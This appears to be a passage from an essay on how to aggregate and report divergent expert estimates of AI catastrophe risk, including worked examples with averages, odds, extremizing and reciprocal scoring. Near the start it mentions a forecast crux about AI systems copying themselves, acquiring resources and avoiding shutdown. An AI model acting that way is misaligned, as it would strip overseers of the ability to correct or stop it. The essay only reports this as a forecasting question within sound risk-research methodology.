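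The participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes and collected forecasts on the most promising. The crux expected to reduce the disagreement most was whether, by the end of 2030, an evaluation group such as METR would conclude that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with a typical pair, whose estimates of the risk were 0.2% and 22.9%. If evaluators found these abilities, the gap would grow to about 30 percentage points, because the worried person would become much more worried. If they didn't, it would shrink to about 19 points. When each result is weighted by its probability, the expected reduction in the gap is only about one point, or 5%.

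Other evidence would push the sides further apart. One question was whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would say by 2030 that they had halved their estimates of the risk. The worried group would follow those researchers, but most sceptics would ignore them. Learning the answer would be expected to increase a typical pair's disagreement by about 10%.

The groups were closer on a broader, longer-term question. The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that within a thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life very bad. Much of their dispute was therefore about timing. The worried group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

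Researchers who try to settle their disputes with experiments often don't change their minds either, so these participants may not have been unusually stubborn. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated. Anyone who needs a single estimate of AI risk should expect to combine the estimates of groups that have heard each other out and still disagree.

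### Three ways to combine the same estimates

Suppose that AI researchers and social scientists have both estimated a chain with three links. The figures are invented.

| Link | AI researchers | Social scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI systems exist | 70% | 50% |
| Institutions fail to respond in time, if such systems exist | 50% | 20% |
| Catastrophe follows, if institutions fail | 20% | 5% |
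| **Risk of catastrophe** | **7%** | **0.5%** |

The simplest method is to average the two totals, which gives 3.75%. Statisticians call this a linear pool, and it can use unequal weights if one group has been more accurate on seed questions.

Another method is to take the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 7% becomes odds of 0.0753 and 0.5% becomes odds of 0.00503. Multiplying these odds and taking the square root gives 0.0194, which converts back to a probability of 1.9%.

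The third method takes the estimate for each link from the group that knows most about it. If the social scientists supply the estimate for the institutional link and the AI researchers supply the other two, the risk is 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 2.8%.

The first two methods suit different beliefs about why the groups disagree. The plain average suits someone who thinks one group is right and each is equally likely to be the right one, because it is the probability that follows from that belief. The geometric mean makes more sense if both groups are trying to measure the same thing and each is about as likely to be several times too high as several times too low.

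For rare events, the choice of average matters a great deal. The plain average of the final medians in the adversarial collaboration, 20% and 0.12%, is 10%, while their geometric mean is 1.7%. The plain average of a high and a very low estimate is always about half the high one, so it hardly matters whether the sceptics say 0.1% or 0.001%. With the geometric mean, however, one extreme answer can dominate the result. One sceptic in the collaboration put the risk at 0.0000001%. Combined with a worried participant's 30%, this gives a plain average of 15% and a geometric mean of 0.002%. Few people can tell a chance of one in a billion from one in a million, so a geometric mean should probably use each group's median rather than every individual's estimate.

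Averaging each link and then multiplying gives another answer, 0.6 × 0.35 × 0.125, or 2.6%. This is lower than 3.75% because it splits up the AI researchers' estimates, which are more pessimistic at every link. Mara and Jonas differ on only one link, so averaging that link or averaging their totals gives the same 5.5%.

### When mixing links is invalid

The second and third links are conditional probabilities, so groups that supply different links must have the same conditions in mind. Suppose both groups hold exactly the same views about what governments would do if dangerous systems existed:

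| Government response | Probability | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate rules in time | 50% | 0% |
| Weak or late rules | 30% | 10% |
| No rules | 20% | 35% |

The AI researchers count weak or late rules as a failure, so they put the chance of failure at 50%. The social scientists count only the last row as a failure, so they put it at 20%. The AI researchers also put the chance that dangerous systems exist at 70% and the chance of catastrophe after a failure at 20%, which makes the risk 7%. Although the two groups did not disagree about governments, multiplying the social scientists' 20% by the AI researchers' other two figures gives only 2.8%.

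Something similar has happened in real studies. The Delphi study described "pragmatic" measures only briefly, and it acknowledges that experts may have imagined different policies. In the adversarial collaboration, participants could read a question about AI regulation in two ways. They could estimate the effect of the regulation itself, or they could treat its adoption as a sign that AI had become frightening enough for governments to act. Rosenberg and colleagues think most participants did the latter. If a political scientist used the first reading and an AI researcher used the second, their conditional forecasts wouldn't belong in the same chain.

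Mixing also fails if the probability of one link depends on details of another that the group estimating it never saw. Suppose the AI researchers' 70% chance that dangerous systems arrive consists of 40% for a sudden arrival and 30% for a gradual one. The social scientists imagined a gradual arrival when they gave institutions a 20% chance of failing. They would have said 60% for a sudden arrival. The chance that dangerous systems arrive and institutions fail is then 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 30%. With a 20% chance of catastrophe after that, the risk is 6% rather than 2.8%.

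Neither mistake shows up in the arithmetic, because 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.2 looks equally valid with or without it. The groups have to agree on written definitions before they start, and the social scientists should give a separate estimate for each situation, as on the withdrawal question. It also helps to show both groups the combined chain and ask whether anyone finds it believable as a whole.

Someone must also decide whose estimate to use for the last link. Whether a catastrophe follows depends on what the AI systems can do and on how well societies cope once prevention has failed. Using the social scientists' estimate for this link as well would lower the overall risk estimate from 2.8% to 0.7%. An organiser who can't justify choosing either group could average the two estimates for that link alone, which gives an overall risk of 1.75%.

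Specialists may also decline to answer questions outside their field. Ordinary averaging needs every expert to answer every question, and each expert's answers to be consistent with one another. *Aggregating probabilistic forecasts from incoherent and abstaining experts* describes a method that relaxes both requirements, so an economist could skip a question about AI capabilities and stay on the panel. The method wouldn't help if experts understood the same question differently without realising it.

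### Why an average of good forecasts can be miscalibrated

Even if everyone understands the question the same way, averaging has a flaw. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) report in *Combining probability forecasts* that any weighted average of two or more different, calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated, unless one forecast gets all the weight.

To see why, suppose 10% of new technologies cause a serious accident in their first year. An engineer looks for design faults and a sociologist looks for signs that managers ignore warnings. Each gives 30% when they find a problem, which happens in a fifth of cases, and 5% when they don't. Both are perfectly calibrated. If their clues are independent once we know whether an accident is coming, then in 1,000 cases:

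| Forecasts | Cases | Average forecast | Accidents actually happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say 30% | 58 | 30% | 62% of the time |
| One says 30%, the other 5% | 284 | 17.5% | 17% of the time |
| Both say 5% | 658 | 5% | 2.4% of the time |

When both experts find a problem, there are two separate reasons to expect an accident, but averaging their estimates counts them as one. The average is too close to the middle, whether the estimates are high or low.

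Ideally, experts would combine what they know instead of their forecasts. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) quotes an earlier explanation of why this is rarely possible: there may be too much data, companies may keep it confidential, and experts often can't say what their intuitions rest on. All three obstacles apply to AI risk. Experts can partly make up for this by exchanging reasons before they give their final estimates, so that a sociologist who hears about a design fault can take it into account directly.

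Averaging can also correct for overconfidence, since Gneiting and Ranjan show that it tends to make forecasts less confident. Many of the political and economic experts with measured records were overconfident, so a plain average of their forecasts might be better calibrated than the individual forecasts.

### When to extremize

To extremize is to push a combined forecast further in the direction in which the evidence already points. The simplest version raises the combined odds to a power a, which is greater than 1:

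extremized odds = (combined odds)^a

Extremizing moves forecasts further from 50%. A study that Satopää (2014) cites found that it improved averaged forecasts of international events. It has two common justifications. One is that each forecaster knows something the others don't, as in the accident example. The other, from *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, is that random errors pull an average towards 50%. If someone's best estimate is 98%, random error can raise their forecast by at most two points but can lower it by many more. The second reason doesn't apply to medians or, arguably, to the geometric mean of the odds.

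But 50% is often the wrong starting point. When the engineer and the sociologist both say 30%, the simple formula would lower their combined forecast, whereas the true figure is 62%. *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* recommends moving away from the base rate instead:

extremized odds = base-rate odds × (combined odds / base-rate odds)^a

With a base rate of 10% and a equal to 2, the geometric mean of the experts' odds now gives exactly the right answer in every row of the accident table, because there are two experts and their clues don't overlap. If they had read the same report, the right value of a would be 1, which means no extremizing. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* likewise finds that the best amount of extremizing depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. Sometimes it is better to adjust towards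 the base rate instead, especially when some forecasts are above it and others below.

For AI risk, nobody knows the base rate. Start from the invented chain's geometric mean of 1.9% and set a to 1.5:

| Starting point | Extremized risk |
|---|---|
| 50% (the simple formula) | 0.3% |
| 5% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 2.6% |

The first result is lower than either group's estimate, and the direction of the adjustment depends on a base rate that someone has to make up. The best value of *a* is equally uncertain. AI researchers and social scientists probably know different things, which favours extremizing, but after several rounds of discussion they have shared much of what they know. Ranjan and Gneiting's remedy reshapes the average with a curve. According to *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, forecasters can fit such a curve by maximum likelihood, but this requires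 past forecasts with known outcomes.

It is therefore reasonable to extremize forecasts of the first steps towards AI regulation, because there are hundreds of resolved questions to learn from, and to leave estimates of catastrophe as they are.

### Scoring answers that nobody can check

People have little reason to think hard about a question that won't resolve until 2100. Reciprocal scoring, which the 2022 tournament used, gives them a reason. For example, an organiser could divide forty political scientists into two panels that can't communicate, and ask both how likely governments are to fail to act in time. The closer a member's answer is to the other panel's median, the more that member earns. A member who expects the other panel to weigh the evidence carefully should do the same, because that is the best way to predict its answer.

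The method also works for conditional forecasts whose condition may never be met, which ordinary scoring rules can't handle. Nobody has to wait, so the organiser can pay people the same week.

The weakness of scoring panel members by how closely their answers match another panel's is that it rewards consensus. Suppose one member used to work for a regulator and has good reason to put the chance of failure at 60%, but expects the other panel to say 20%. If the penalty is the squared difference, the member expects a penalty of (0.60 − 0.20)², or 0.16, for answering honestly and none for answering 20%. The person with the most valuable information therefore has the strongest incentive to hide it. If others reason the same way, both panels may settle on 20% even though many members privately disagree, and their agreement would look like independent confirmation.

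As a precaution, the organiser can ask each member for two numbers, their own belief and a prediction of the other panel's median, and score only the prediction. But then members have no reward for thinking carefully about their own belief, which is the number the organiser wants. The 2022 tournament also showed that good predictions don't prove good judgment. Paying partly for related questions that resolve within a year would give members at least some reward for being right. The organiser should use reciprocal scores to encourage effort, not to decide which group deserves more weight.

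### When to publish the estimates separately

Readers who see only a single combined figure may not realize that nobody believes it. In the invented chain, the combined risk is 3.75%, which is just over half of one group's estimate and more than seven times the other's.

Whether this matters depends on the decision. Suppose a government would fund an expensive safety programme if the risk were above some threshold. If the threshold is 0.1%, both groups' estimates support the programme, so there is no need to combine them. One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration similarly said that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity should get the same policy response. If the threshold is 1%, the groups' estimates support different decisions, though all three main ways of combining them favour the programme. If it is 3%, only the plain average favours the programme. The decision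 then depends on the choice of formula, and the government should see the two estimates separately, along with the link that contributes most to the gap, which here is the last one, where the groups differ by a factor of four.

Separate estimates are also better if the groups answered different questions or disagree about values. In the Delphi study, some of the disagreement was about which companies ought to be responsible for preventing harm. More data wouldn't settle that, and averaging two moral views doesn't produce a better-informed one.

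In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger argues for reporting the estimates of experts and accurate forecasters separately. People can then say whether they are more or less worried than each group, and why, though both groups may still be wrong.

*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, goes further and questions whether each group should give a single probability. It describes a die on which one side is known to have a star and three others might have one. It calls the 1/6 chance of rolling the side known to have a star "belief", and the 4/6 chance of rolling a side that has or might have one "plausibility". A group that answered "between 1/6 and 4/6" would show how little it knew, which a single figure in the middle would hide. Someone setting an insurance premium still needs one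 number, but can publish the range beside it.

### Choosing the method before seeing the answers

All of these choices give an organiser a lot of freedom. Here are six defensible ways to combine the same two sets of estimates:

| Method | Combined risk |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized from 50% with a = 1.5 | 0.3% |
| Last two links from the social scientists | 0.7% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.9% |
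| Average of each link, then multiply | 2.6% |
| Only the institutional link from the social scientists | 2.8% |
| Average of the totals | 3.75% |

The highest result is about fourteen times the lowest, a gap as wide as the original one between the groups. An organiser who is worried about AI could choose the last row, one who isn't could choose the first, and each could cite published research in support. This could happen without dishonesty, because people naturally look for errors in a result that seems too high but not in one that seems about right. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* raises the same concern about the extremizing factor, which is another number someone can adjust.

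The best protection is to fix the method before collecting any estimates. The organiser should write down the definition of each link, which group will estimate it, the formula, the weights and any extremizing, and give a dated copy to someone outside the project. Ideally, someone who doesn't know which group is more worried should decide which group estimates each link. If the organiser later finds a serious mistake, such as two groups using different definitions of failure, they can correct it but should also publish the result of the original plan.

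For Mara and Jonas, this means agreeing on whose estimate about governments they will accept before they hear it. If they choose a panel of political scientists and it puts the chance that governments fail at 20%, their shared estimate of the risk becomes 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4, or 4%. Mara will probably think that is too high and Jonas too low, but neither can accuse the other of picking the panel for its answer.
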